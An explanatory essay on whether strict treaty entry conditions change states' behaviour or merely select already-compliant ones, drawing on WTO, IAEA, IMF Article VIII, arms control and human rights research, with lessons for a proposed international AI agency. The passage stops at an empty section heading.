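# Do strict entry conditions change states or only select them? Lessons for an international AI agency

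## What entry conditions are and why compliance figures mislead

An entry condition is something a state must do, stop doing or promise before an international body admits it. A government that wants to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees common rules of trade among its members, has to bring its economic and trade policies into line with those rules. It also has to negotiate with existing members how far it will open its markets, according to the WTO. Other bodies and treaties admit any state willing to accept their obligations. The founders of a new body or treaty have to decide how much to require of states before they join.

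States generally keep the treaties they join, but this doesn't show that the terms on which they joined caused them to comply. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) points out two possible explanations. States may comply because the legal commitment compels them to. Or the circumstances that led them to sign may also have led them to comply, in which case they would have behaved the same way without the treaty.

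### How a state joins

States usually join a large treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it commits a state to rather little. The signature expresses willingness to continue the treaty-making process and obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* gives this definition. It is published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. A state consents to the treaty's obligations themselves when it ratifies. The time between the two steps lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires.

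A state that never signed a treaty can join by accession, a single act with the same legal effect as ratification. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines both as acts by which a state establishes its consent to be bound. Each treaty determines who may accede and on what conditions. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, some treaties allow all other states to accede and some only a limited number. Unless the treaty prohibits it, a state can also enter a reservation, a declaration that exempts it from certain provisions, so long as this does not conflict with the treaty's purpose. A member with a perfect compliance record may therefore be bound by only some of the treaty's provisions.

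Founding members often face different entry conditions from states that join later. Under the IAEA's Statute, states that belonged to the United Nations or one of its specialized agencies became initial members by signing within ninety days and then ratifying. Every later applicant needs the approval of the General Conference, which includes all members, on the recommendation of the smaller Board of Governors. Both bodies must determine that the applicant is "able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership".

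Conditions also differ in when they fall due. Much of what the WTO requires is work on laws and policies that applicants do before they enter. The IAEA judges a state at the moment of entry, more on what it can and will do than on what it has already done. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* of 1968 leaves much of the work until after entry. Any state may accede at any time. On joining, a state without nuclear weapons promises to accept safeguards, the checks by which the IAEA verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It must start negotiating the safeguards agreement no later than the day it deposits its instrument of accession, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. A state can therefore be a full party in good standing for a year and a half before the checks begin.

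### Compliance and effect

Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever its cause. To learn whether a body made any difference, one needs the counterfactual, which is what the state would have done had it not joined or sought to join. The treaty effect is the difference between this and what the state does. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, calls this difference effectiveness and asks whether the state would have acted otherwise without the law.

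A body can end up with compliant members in two ways. Screening means that states already inclined to comply join and the others stay out. Constraining means that a state behaves differently than it otherwise would.

One body can have a higher compliance rate than another yet change the behaviour of fewer states. In an invented example, two bodies both require members to open a certain kind of factory to inspectors. Body A admits eight states that already open their factories and would have gone on doing so anyway. Body B admits ten states, of which two already complied, five start complying because of the body, and three break the rule after joining.

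| | Body A | Body B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 10 |
| Would have complied anyway | 8 | 2 |
| Changed because of the body | 0 | 5 |
| In breach | 0 | 3 |
| Compliance | 100% | 70% |
| Compliance without the body | 100% | 20% |
| Treaty effect, in percentage points | 0 | 50 |

Anyone who ranks the two by compliance will put Body A first, although it opened no factory that was not open already.

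Comparing members with outsiders does not solve the problem. Suppose that ten states stay out of each body and that none of the ten complies. Write M for the members' compliance, N for the outsiders', and M₀ for the compliance the members would have shown without the body. Then

M − N = (M − M₀) + (M₀ − N)

The first bracket is the treaty's effect on its members. The second is the difference between joiners and non-joiners that would have existed anyway, and crediting it to the treaty is called selection bias. For Body A, the gap between members and outsiders is 100 points, all of which would have existed without the treaty. For Body B, the gap is 70 points, of which 50 are the treaty's effect and 20 would have existed anyway. A researcher who treats the whole gap as the treaty's effect will overstate Body B's effect by 20 points and credit Body A with a 100-point effect when it had none.

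But nobody observes M₀. Von Stein compares this problem to a badly run drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the medicine. The sick take it and the healthy decline because of side effects, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the disease. The bias makes the drug look worse than it is, but it usually makes treaties look better, since the "healthy" states are the ones that sign. Doctors solve this by assigning patients at random. No one can assign states to treaties at random, so researchers look for outsiders that resemble the members in wealth, politics and other measurable traits. They cannot measure some things that matter, such as a government's political will, which may affect both whether it joins and how it behaves later.

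Real cases of Body A are not hard to find. Meyer cites Russia under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate agreement that set emission limits relative to 1990. The Soviet economy collapsed after that year, so Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified, for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that most treaties that limit harmful behaviour, such as tariffs or arms increases, require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. They call the size of the required departure depth. The same rule can be deep for one state and shallow for another. The factory rule requires no change from Body A's members, while in Body B it requires eight states out of ten to change, and five of them do.

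The opposite mistake is to read breach as proof that a rule does nothing. One of Body B's three rule-breakers might have opened nine out of ten of its factories to inspectors and still count as in breach. Meyer suggests that human rights treaties could work like this, with low compliance at any given moment and real improvement over time. On this account, some governments know they will fall short but join because they want the pressure. Compliance is still a useful measure, and Putnam (2019) calls discarding it an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. Compliance figures show where members fall short of a rule, though they cannot show on their own what members would have done without it.

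### Screening and constraining in the same body

Body B both screens states and changes them. Two of its ten members already complied, while none of the ten outsiders did, so there was some screening at entry. But five other members changed, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint.

A single state can be both screened and constrained. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that we should expect this if treaties are serious commitments. Ratifying a treaty takes political effort and breaking it damages a government's reputation, so mainly governments that mean to comply will join, which is the screening effect. But circumstances change in ways that the government did not foresee, and a breach that looked pointless at entry may look attractive in a crisis five years later. A government that has staked its reputation will try harder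 to avoid the breach than an uncommitted one in the same position. Such a state would have complied anyway in its first year of membership but complies because of the treaty in its sixth, so whether it belongs with Body B's two or with its five depends on the year of the count.

### Change before, at and after entry

A condition can constrain a state at three points. Before entry, the state may rewrite its laws to qualify. Changes that a state makes because it expects or wants to join are called anticipatory compliance. A body encourages them through conditionality, which means withholding membership or its benefits until the state meets the stated conditions. At entry, the state may take on a new obligation and carry it out the same day, as when a lower tariff takes effect with membership. After entry, it may fulfil a promise that falls due later, or keep an old one that it would otherwise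 have broken.

The measured effect depends heavily on when states change. Suppose that of Body B's five changed states, two changed while they were applying, one on the day of entry and two some years later. A researcher who compares the year before entry with the year after will find four states complying before and five after, an apparent effect of 10 points when the true effect is still 50.

The same goes for Body A. Its effect is zero only because the example assumes that its eight members would have opened their factories anyway. If all eight had opened them in order to get in, the effect would be 100 points, but every compliance report after entry would be the same.

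Early change does not prove that the condition worked, either, since states also reform for reasons of their own. This is part of a long-running dispute over the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under Article VIII of its founding agreement, a member can commit not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The IMF has usually urged members to commit only once they have cut their restrictions. Von Stein found that the share of states with restrictions drops sharply about four years before they commit, and took this as a sign that states may commit because they have already liberalized. Simmons and Hopkins reply that a government that expects to commit has good reason to prepare, and that such change should count as an effect of the treaty. Settling the dispute would require knowing why states removed their restrictions, not just when.

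### Why this matters for an AI agency

In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up an international AI body in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Two months later, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Only a few states, here called frontier states, have developers of such models in their jurisdiction. Suppose an agency admits any state that promises to test the most capable models developed on its territory before their release. A non-frontier state would meet this condition as soon as it joined, without doing anything, because it would have no such models to test. If sixty of these states joined, the agency could truthfully report 100% compliance before a single test had taken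 place. Frontier states might stay out, or join on terms that match what their companies already do. Either way, every member would comply, and development of the most capable systems would go on as before.

### Four positions

There are roughly four views of what entry conditions do. The most sceptical is that they only screen, admitting states that already comply without changing anyone's conduct. A second is that conditions and commitments do change states, through what states must do to qualify and what they would lose by breaking a promise later. A third is that demanding terms mostly screen, but that screening is itself useful as a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to take it. The fourth favours low-bar entry, which requires little or no policy change beforehand, and relies on socialization, the change in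 a state's aims or habits that comes from contact with other members and their norms.

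## The case that strict conditions only admit states that already comply

The sceptical position grew out of a 1990s dispute about why states keep their treaties. One side, which Downs and colleagues called the "managerial" school, included the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes and the political scientists Oran Young and Ronald Mitchell. They held that states mostly comply, that punishment has little to do with it, and that treaty-makers should focus on helping states comply. Downs and colleagues accepted most of the school's facts but rejected its conclusion. Scholars well outside the two camps also agreed that compliance was high. According to Simmons, even Hans Morgenthau, who thought that interest and power drive states, accepted that it was fairly widespread.

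The best argument that strict entry conditions only admit states that already comply comes from the reply to the managerial school, though neither side of that debate was writing about them.

### The managerial view

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states tend to comply for three ordinary reasons. Officials are short of time, and following an existing rule takes less time than recalculating its costs and benefits. Ministries operate by rules, so anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. And states consent to their obligations, usually after long negotiations in which many departments and interest groups have a say, so the final text tends to suit those who must follow it.

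Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent breaches to three causes. The first is ambiguity. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, prohibited import quotas, so American trade lawyers under President Nixon devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales. Whether this broke the rules was open to argument. The second cause is weak capacity. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of these chemicals they consumed. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. The third cause is time. Large social and economic changes take years, so a state may appear to be in breach while it is still making them. Chayes and Chayes consider deliberate violations infrequent.

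If that is right, punishment mostly addresses the wrong problem. Chayes and Chayes recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial assistance, and more transparency. Young, whom Downs and colleagues quote, considers arrangements that rely on enforcement "not of much use in international society". Mitchell adds that a state which retaliates by breaking the treaty itself will hurt compliant members, and may not hurt the violator enough to change its behaviour.

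### States choose the treaties they keep

Downs and colleagues reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who supports cuts to music budgets wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She hears about equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. She can't learn anything about rehearsals from counting mistakes unless she accounts for the difficulty of the pieces.

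In the analogy, treaties are the pieces, breaches are the mistakes and enforcement is the rehearsals. States can write whatever treaties they like, and they will rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to keep breaking. If they are also unwilling to punish breaches, they will avoid any treaty that parties would keep only under threat of punishment. The treaties they do make are therefore ones they would keep with little or no enforcement. A researcher who studies those treaties will find high compliance and few punishments, even if enforcement is essential for anything more demanding.

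Governments then make a second choice when they decide whether to join. Those that would find the terms burdensome can stay out. Von Stein later tried to measure this second kind of selection in the IMF.

The two sides partly agree. Chayes and Chayes themselves point out that a state need not join a treaty that goes against its interests, and that negotiators who doubt the prospects for compliance may settle for a looser one. They also say that no one can measure the general level of compliance, and ask how one should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption, so the orchestra story does not refute it, but the story does leave them without evidence that states could comply with a much more demanding treaty without enforcement.

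The main disagreement is about what a loose treaty leads to. Chayes and Chayes think it is common and sensible to ask little of states at first and tighten the rules with experience. Their example is the ozone treaties. The first, in 1985, contained no substantive obligations. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required states to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out.

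Downs and colleagues read the same history as showing that the treaty required little more than states would have done anyway. They note that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, and cite an analysis by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler which found that the protocol codified reductions that polluters were prepared to make voluntarily. Downs (1998) adds in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the main American producers had responded to the evidence of danger by developing substitutes, which gave them a reason to lobby for the treaty. This reading is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Polluters could also have made the early cuts because they expected the treaty to require them, and producers may have looked for substitutes partly because they saw regulation coming.

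### Why deeper cuts need more punishment

Downs and colleagues use a simple model of tariffs to explain why states may avoid deep treaties.

Two states each charge a 100 percent tariff, which is the best choice for each given what the other charges. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more if only the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A treaty commits both states to the same cut. If one cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a set number of periods, and tariffs go back up.

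Write B for what a state gains in each period from the treaty, compared with having no treaty, and G for the extra amount it can gain by cheating for one period. A cheat collects G now and loses B in every period of punishment. Later losses count for less than present gains, and the discount factor, δ, says how much less. It is the weight that a state gives to a benefit one period away relative to the same benefit today. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent: a benefit of 100 next year is worth 95 now. In a standard game of this kind, a punishment lasting T periods deters cheating if

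G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

With δ at 0.95, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for a punishment lasting two periods, 7.6 for ten, and 19 for one that never ends. So if a state would gain more than nineteen times the treaty's benefit per period by cheating once, even the permanent collapse of the treaty would not deter it.

Deeper tariff cuts raise both the benefit of the treaty (B) and the gain from cheating (G), but G rises faster. Each state starts from its own preferred tariff, so a small cut does it almost no harm, while the other side's cut benefits it immediately. Each further cut does more harm than the last. In the approximation that Downs and colleagues give in an appendix, doubling the cut quadruples G, while B, for small cuts, only about doubles.

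In one model of a tariff treaty, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, from a tariff of 100 to 95. The deepest cut that any punishment can sustain is 37.19 percent, which lowers the tariff to about 63. With a deeper cut, a state gains by cheating even if that ends the treaty permanently.

The exact figures depend on the model's inputs, so 37 percent is not a limit on real tariff cuts. The discount factor alone makes a large difference. At 0.8, endless punishment deters a gain of only four times the benefit, so two governments that cared mainly about the next election could sustain only a shallower treaty. With different inputs, deeper treaties still need heavier punishment, and some are still too deep for any punishment to sustain.

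A state that cheats must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. The punishment does not have to match the harm to the victim or take the form of higher tariffs. Downs lists fines, withheld loans and exclusion from other agreements as alternatives. The model does not cover treaties that only coordinate states, such as rules for bank transfers between countries or for emergencies at sea, because no state gains by breaking those rules alone.

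Every treaty that lasts in the model has perfect compliance, which matters for the screening position because the compliance record alone cannot distinguish a 5 percent treaty from a 37 percent one. Both treaties change behaviour, since without a treaty, both states would charge 100 percent. The model explains why states that dislike enforcement end up with shallow treaties, but it gives no reason to think that those treaties have no effect.

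### The hard cases

If the argument is right, treaties without enforcement should mostly be shallow, and the exceptions should run into trouble. Downs and colleagues find that American arms control agreements after 1945 were mostly shallow. A 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at existing levels. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

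Some later agreements fit the theory less well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent. Neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues admit that there is "no easy answer" here, but they suspect that these treaties were shallower than they look, because the arms build-up they would be compared with belonged to a political system that no longer exists. This explanation is more plausible for START than for the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is also risky, because if a sceptic can reclassify any deep treaty as shallow once its members have kept it, no treaty could count against the theory.

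The evidence of noncompliance is stronger. After the First World War, the leading naval powers agreed to limit their fleets in the Washington Naval Treaty. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20 percent larger than announced. The treaty left terms such as "naval base" undefined, but vague wording cannot explain why the ships exceeded their announced size.

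GATT members repeatedly broke trade rules to please domestic industries. The United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus, and Canada limited exports of unprocessed salmon and herring. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, the worst offenders were often rich states that could have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others ignored the rules.

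The managerial school can answer some of this. Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes cheat on purpose, and give the example of a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that breached a treaty limiting missile defences. The treaty survived, and after years of argument the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to a motorway speed limit, which still works even though the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over it. On this view, GATT should be judged by whether violations stayed at a level its members could tolerate.

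They are also wary of the remedy. The United States often threatened trade sanctions on its own authority, and they argue that any compliance this gained has to be weighed against the damage to the agreed procedure for settling disputes.

Downs doubts that ambiguity and weak capacity are entirely innocent explanations for breaches. Negotiators often leave a clause vague because they could not agree, and a government may then use the ambiguity to excuse a breach it intended. If the vagueness were accidental, states would be eager to clear it up once a problem appeared. Capacity is also partly a choice, since governments decide how much to spend on carrying out a treaty. And if the usual response to a breach is financial help, other states may conclude that breaches are not so urgent. These suspicions are fair, but they don't explain the many poor countries that failed to file ozone reports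 because they lacked the expertise.

Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. No one could easily check compliance, and tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 states required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it no longer mixed with oil. The tanks were expensive and owners had strong incentives not to install them, but compliance came close to 100 percent.

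Chayes and Chayes argue that the new rule worked because the authorities could easily check compliance. Downs and colleagues point to the penalty. Ports could detain a tanker without the right certificate or turn it away, and a single day's detention cost the operator some $20,000. Mitchell (1994), whose research both sides draw on, stresses prevention, describing a structure of rules that "coerced compliance by preventing most violations".

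These explanations fit together fairly well, since a port can detain a ship only if its inspectors can see what is missing. More importantly, the tanker rule shows that high compliance doesn't always mean a rule required little. Nearly all owners installed the costly equipment, though they had strong reasons to avoid it. The rule also worked much like an entry condition, since ports admitted ships only if they met the standard.

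### Depth and enforcement in fifty agreements

The managerial school often pointed out that international bodies hardly ever punish anyone. Downs replies that this supports neither side. If a threat works, no one has to carry it out, so punishment will be rare both where enforcement is irrelevant and where it is highly effective.

He and two colleagues therefore examined the text of fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or nothing beyond non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify. The other ten named specific sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law.

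Next they scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, and found a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The agreements associated with the largest changes in behaviour also tended to have the strongest enforcement. Trade followed a similar course. When states deepened their commitments in the negotiations that created the WTO, they also ended the losing party's power to veto a ruling. Downs believes the states would not have reached agreement otherwise.

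The correlation is strong, but the depth scores may be inflated. The team measured depth as the change in behaviour since signature, using recent published accounts of each agreement's impact. If those accounts include changes that states would have made anyway, the scores overstate the treaty's effect. Two years earlier, Downs had accused the managerial school of crediting treaties with such changes. He calls the measure crude and asks readers to treat the data with "a healthy dose of skepticism".

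Even with perfect scores, the study would show only that states attach enforcement to deep agreements, not that they need to. The cleanest test would compare deep agreements that differ only in whether they have enforcement. Downs notes that too few unenforced ones exist for this comparison. He relies instead on individual mismatches between depth and enforcement, such as the fisheries commissions and the early GATT, which had the compliance problems his theory predicts.

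### What follows for entry conditions

The same reasoning applies to admission. Founders write the entry conditions, and they are unlikely to write one that would exclude them or require a change they do not want. Other states then weigh the benefits of membership against the changes they would have to make to qualify, and those that already comply would have to make none.

Body A's factory rule required no change from its eight members, but it would look severe to the ten states outside, because each would have to change to meet it. The number of states a condition keeps out does not measure its depth for the states that get in, though people tend to judge strictness by that number. A body can tighten its conditions enough to exclude half its potential members and still have no effect on the rest.

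The tariff model implies that the more a promise requires of members after entry, the more they can gain by breaking it, and the heavier the penalty has to be. A body that requires a lot but cannot punish breaches should expect few members, vague wording or frequent broken promises.

Yet Downs and colleagues also give a reason to want screening. They suggest that a body could restrict membership to states that will not need to break the rules often. Members could then set a higher standard and enforce it, and might gain more from this than they lose by leaving others out. They say they do not know whether bodies really have to choose between depth and breadth in this way. Two years later they developed a related idea, gradual admission, into a model. If restricting membership does work like this, screening has a treaty effect of its own, because members do things together that they would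 not have done in a larger group, even though no applicant has changed anything to get in.

The evidence does not support the claim that strict conditions *only* screen. Downs and colleagues show that compliance figures cannot prove that a treaty had an effect, but this does not mean it had none. They concede a similar point about enforcement, where showing that the statistics might mislead is "hardly equivalent to establishing its importance". Body A's record would look the same if all its members had changed in order to join, so a perfect record is no better evidence for the sceptic about entry conditions than it was for the managerial school.

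The tariff model leaves out the period before a state joins. Its two states are already parties to the treaty and decide only whether to cheat. A body can keep an applicant waiting until it has changed. This is easy for the body, since it only has to withhold membership, much as a port turns away a tanker without a certificate. A state that wants membership badly enough may then make a change that no later punishment could have induced. Once the state has joined and could reverse that change, the model's limits apply again.

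## The case that conditions and commitments change states

Scholars who think entry conditions and commitments change states have proposed four ways this could happen. A state may reform to get in. Once it has publicly promised to follow a rule, breaking the promise may damage its reputation. Courts, opposition parties and firms may invoke the rule against their own government. And a government that favours reform may join to make the reform hard for its successors to undo. Much of the evidence comes from the political scientist Beth Simmons, who has studied the IMF's Article VIII and human rights treaties.

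### Reform to win admission

A body has leverage over an applicant if it can withhold something the applicant wants. Let V be what membership is worth to a government and C what the required reform would cost it. Let p be the government's estimate of its chance of admission if it reforms, and q its estimate if it does not. Reform pays if

(p − q)V > C

Suppose membership is worth 100 to a government and the reform costs 30. If the government thinks the reform would raise its chance of admission from 10 to 90 percent, the expected benefit is 80, so it should reform. If it thinks the reform would raise its chance only from 30 to 50 percent, the expected benefit is 20, which is less than the cost, so it should not.

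Leverage should therefore fail when the benefits are small. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting Article VIII and no penalty for declining it. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current transactions. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) estimates that a member had about a 25 percent chance of accepting within five years of joining the IMF and a 50 percent chance within 31 years.

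It should also fail when governments do not believe what the body tells them. An applicant may suspect that members will find a new objection once it has reformed, which lowers p. Or it may expect members to admit it without reform because they want its market or support, which raises q.

The hardest conditions to meet threaten a government's hold on power. A leader who expects to lose office over a reform does not expect to enjoy the benefits of membership, however large. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) describes a similar realist argument that rulers have no incentive to grant rights to their opponents where domestic politics is brutal.

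If leverage works, states should reform after membership becomes possible, mainly in the areas the conditions cover, and reform should slow if admission starts to look unlikely. If similar states with no prospect of joining made the same reforms at the same time, that would count against leverage. Backsliding after admission would not count against it, because the body can no longer withhold membership.

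Simmons found that IMF borrowers accepted Article VIII at little more than half the rate of other members. Among members that had accepted it, borrowers were also more likely to break it. This is weak evidence against leverage in general, because the IMF doesn't seem to have tried to use its loans as leverage. Its archives suggest that it often advised countries in difficulty to delay the commitment, and temporarily approved restrictions so that borrowers could conserve foreign currency.

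Trade agreements between rich and developing countries are more favourable to the view that conditions and commitments change states. Baccini and Urpelainen (2013), in *Before ratification*, found that developing countries adopted emission standards for cars between signing such agreements and ratifying them. Their explanation is that a government can improve the chances of ratification abroad by adopting policies that benefit influential groups in the partner country. If so, a study that measures change only from ratification onward will miss part of the effect.

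### Reputation

The IMF can declare a member that breaks its obligations ineligible for loans, but it has rarely used its formal remedies. Simmons argues that the pressure to comply comes from investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere. A government that has just lifted its payment restrictions wants them to believe it will not bring the restrictions back. They have reason to doubt this, since the government may want the restrictions again in the next crisis.

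In her account, a government that accepts Article VIII has more to lose by reversing course. It has committed itself to a written standard that the IMF's Executive Board interprets. Regular consultations with IMF staff make breaches easier to see, and foreign firms, governments and lawyers gain grounds for complaint. The promise still leaves some room for emergencies, because when everyone knows conditions are terrible, investors learn little from a breach about how the government will behave in normal ones.

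This argument has testable implications. Governments should comply more when neighbours that compete for the same business comply, and break the rule more readily when many neighbours are breaking it. Governments known for respecting the law at home should be more careful not to break it, since they have more to lose. And the commitment should matter most soon after a state lifts its restrictions, when investors trust it least.

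Simmons found all of these patterns. Breaches of Article VIII clustered by region. A risk-analysis firm rated countries' rule of law for investors, and moving from a low to a high score cut the predicted probability of a breach by 45 percentage points. Whether a country was democratic made little difference. The commitment had its largest effect in the first two or three years after a state lifted restrictions and almost none after six.

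None of this evidence is decisive. Neighbours often suffer the same economic shocks, and although Simmons controlled for several of them, she accepts that she could not completely rule out this explanation. A government that respects the law at home might keep its payments open without any treaty. The pattern over time could also come from screening, if the most determined reformers both make the commitment and hold out through the difficult early years. It would be better evidence if investors punished a restriction more severely when the government had promised not to impose it. The argument would be much weaker if they reacted the same way with or without a promise.

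Reputation is also likely to work better in some fields than others. In a later review, *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, Simmons (2010) notes that reputation is a weak restraint where behaviour is hard to observe or where states have few dealings with each other. Governments also have more than one reputation to look after. In trade, a government may want foreigners to see it as cooperative and voters to see it as quick to protect local jobs.

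Some evidence suggests that legal promises carry extra weight. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz, which Simmons discusses, people were much more likely to oppose a policy after learning that it violated international law. Simmons warns that such opinions do not easily turn into electoral pressure.

### A rule that people at home can invoke

Investors have money at stake when a government blocks payments. Other governments usually have much less at stake when a state mistreats its own citizens, and they seldom make the diplomatic or military sacrifices needed to stop it. Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* therefore looks for the effect of human rights treaties inside the countries that ratify them.

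She describes three ways a treaty can change a state. It can put an issue on the agenda of a government that would otherwise have ignored it. It can give litigants and judges a rule to rely on. And it can encourage people to organize, which they do when they value a right and think they have a chance of securing it. A government may not foresee these effects when it ratifies. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the United Nations convention against torture, and a generation later other governments used it to hold him accountable.

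Xinyuan Dai, whose theory Simmons reviews, argues that even a treaty body without enforcement powers can strengthen compliance by telling voters what their government is doing. This works only if a large group of voters wants the government to comply and the body tells them something they didn't already know.

If domestic pressure drives the improvements, they should be largest in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Most people in stable democracies already have the rights in question, and people in stable autocracies have little hope of winning them. Campaigns and court cases that rely on the treaty should also appear before conduct improves. If conduct improved just as much where nobody could sue or organize, something other than domestic pressure would have to explain the improvement.

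The legal scholar Swaine (2012), in *Ersatz Treaties*, objects that a national constitution or statute might have the same effect as a treaty. Judges and lawyers know domestic law better, and a constitution is usually harder for the next government to change. He also thinks that treaties can shift a government's agenda only within a narrow range. They add little when the government already plans to do what the treaty asks, and are unlikely to move one with very different priorities. Governments can also sign a treaty without ratifying it. The United States took about forty years to ratify the Genocide Convention after signing it, and Swaine suspects that the credit it got for signing reduced the pressure to ratify.

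Two of Swaine's examples show that a treaty's rules can influence a state's law separately from the state's commitment to the treaty. Colombia's revised constitution included provisions that mirrored parts of the United Nations convention on discrimination against women. Being able to present these as internationally recognized rights helped campaigners, but Swaine doubts that it mattered whether Colombia itself was bound. Taiwan cannot formally ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights because it lacks recognized statehood, so it has pursued the covenant's provisions through domestic law.

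If outsiders copy a treaty's rules, the treaty has changed them as well, so comparing members with outsiders will understate the treaty's effect. Such copying also weakens the case for entry conditions, since a published standard may achieve part of the result without anyone having to join. For that case to hold, membership has to achieve something the standard alone does not. Swaine suggests that what membership adds may be mostly international, and points out that in Simmons's own account of women's rights in Japan, the treaty's monitoring committee played a "crucial role".

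### Binding the next government

A government may also join to bind its successors. *Strategic Globalization* (2011) argues that political parties often embrace international commitments to get around domestic obstacles to their policy and electoral aims. Article VIII suits this purpose because a state cannot withdraw its acceptance. Simmons and Hopkins expect the coalition behind a treaty to include people who want to constrain the government as well as those who simply like the policy.

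A treaty cannot physically stop a new government from reversing course. Lock-in depends on the consequences of breach, such as lost investment or lawsuits, and these may only need to last for a few years. Simmons suggests that once a state has left payments unrestricted for a while, it loses the administrative capacity to control them and firms adapt to the new policy. By then the commitment matters less, because few people want to go back. Some countries also add a domestic legal barrier. Argentina's 1994 constitutional reform gave eleven human rights instruments constitutional rank and, as Swaine notes, limited the executive's power to withdraw from them.

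Studying lock-in partly avoids the problem of selection. The government that joined might have complied anyway, but its successor did not choose the commitment. If successors that dislike the policy keep it more often in states that made the commitment than in similar states that did not, the commitment has probably constrained them.

Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, ran a test of this kind on Article VIII. They found that a shift from right to left in a country's executive weakened the commitment's constraining effect, but a significant effect remained. This looks like partial lock-in. Selection could still account for some of the remaining effect, since a right-wing government may find it easier to make a permanent commitment where the left already accepts open payments.

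### Why a binding commitment should also screen

Von Stein's main finding about Article VIII was that the states that accepted it were already inclined to comply. Simmons and Hopkins reply that their theory predicts this. If governments accepted the obligation at random, investors would have no reason to take it seriously. A commitment can reassure people only if governments that do not mean to keep it are reluctant to make it.

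Simmons associates the effort of ratifying with screening and the consequences of breaking a promise with constraint, but the two are connected. People who would lose from a commitment have more reason to fight ratification if they can foresee that it will be hard to reverse, so more binding commitments may also be harder to make.

An invented example shows how a single penalty can both screen and constrain. Three governments are thinking of joining a treaty that bans payment restrictions. Membership is worth 4 to each, there is a 50 percent chance of a crisis, and a member that imposes restrictions incurs a penalty of 10. The governments differ only in how much they would gain by restricting payments in a crisis.

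| Government | Gain from restricting in a crisis | Expected cost of joining | Joins? | Restricts in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Second | 6 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Third | 20 | 5 | No | Yes |

The first two states would comply in a crisis because the penalty is larger than their gain from restricting payments. By joining, they lose half of that gain on average, which is less than membership is worth, so they join. The third would break the rule and incur the penalty, so it would lose 5 on average by joining, and it stays out. Without the penalty, all three would join and restrict payments in a crisis.

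A researcher who studied these governments would correctly find that the members had less to gain from restrictions than the outsider did. But the treaty still had an effect, because both members would have imposed restrictions without it.

Screening can also occur without constraint. Von Stein suggests that the effort of qualifying for Article VIII may deter governments that do not intend to comply. Members would then comply even if a breach had no consequences. Her estimates allow for some constraint in the first year after a state lifts its restrictions, and almost none after that.

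### Who gets the credit for change before entry

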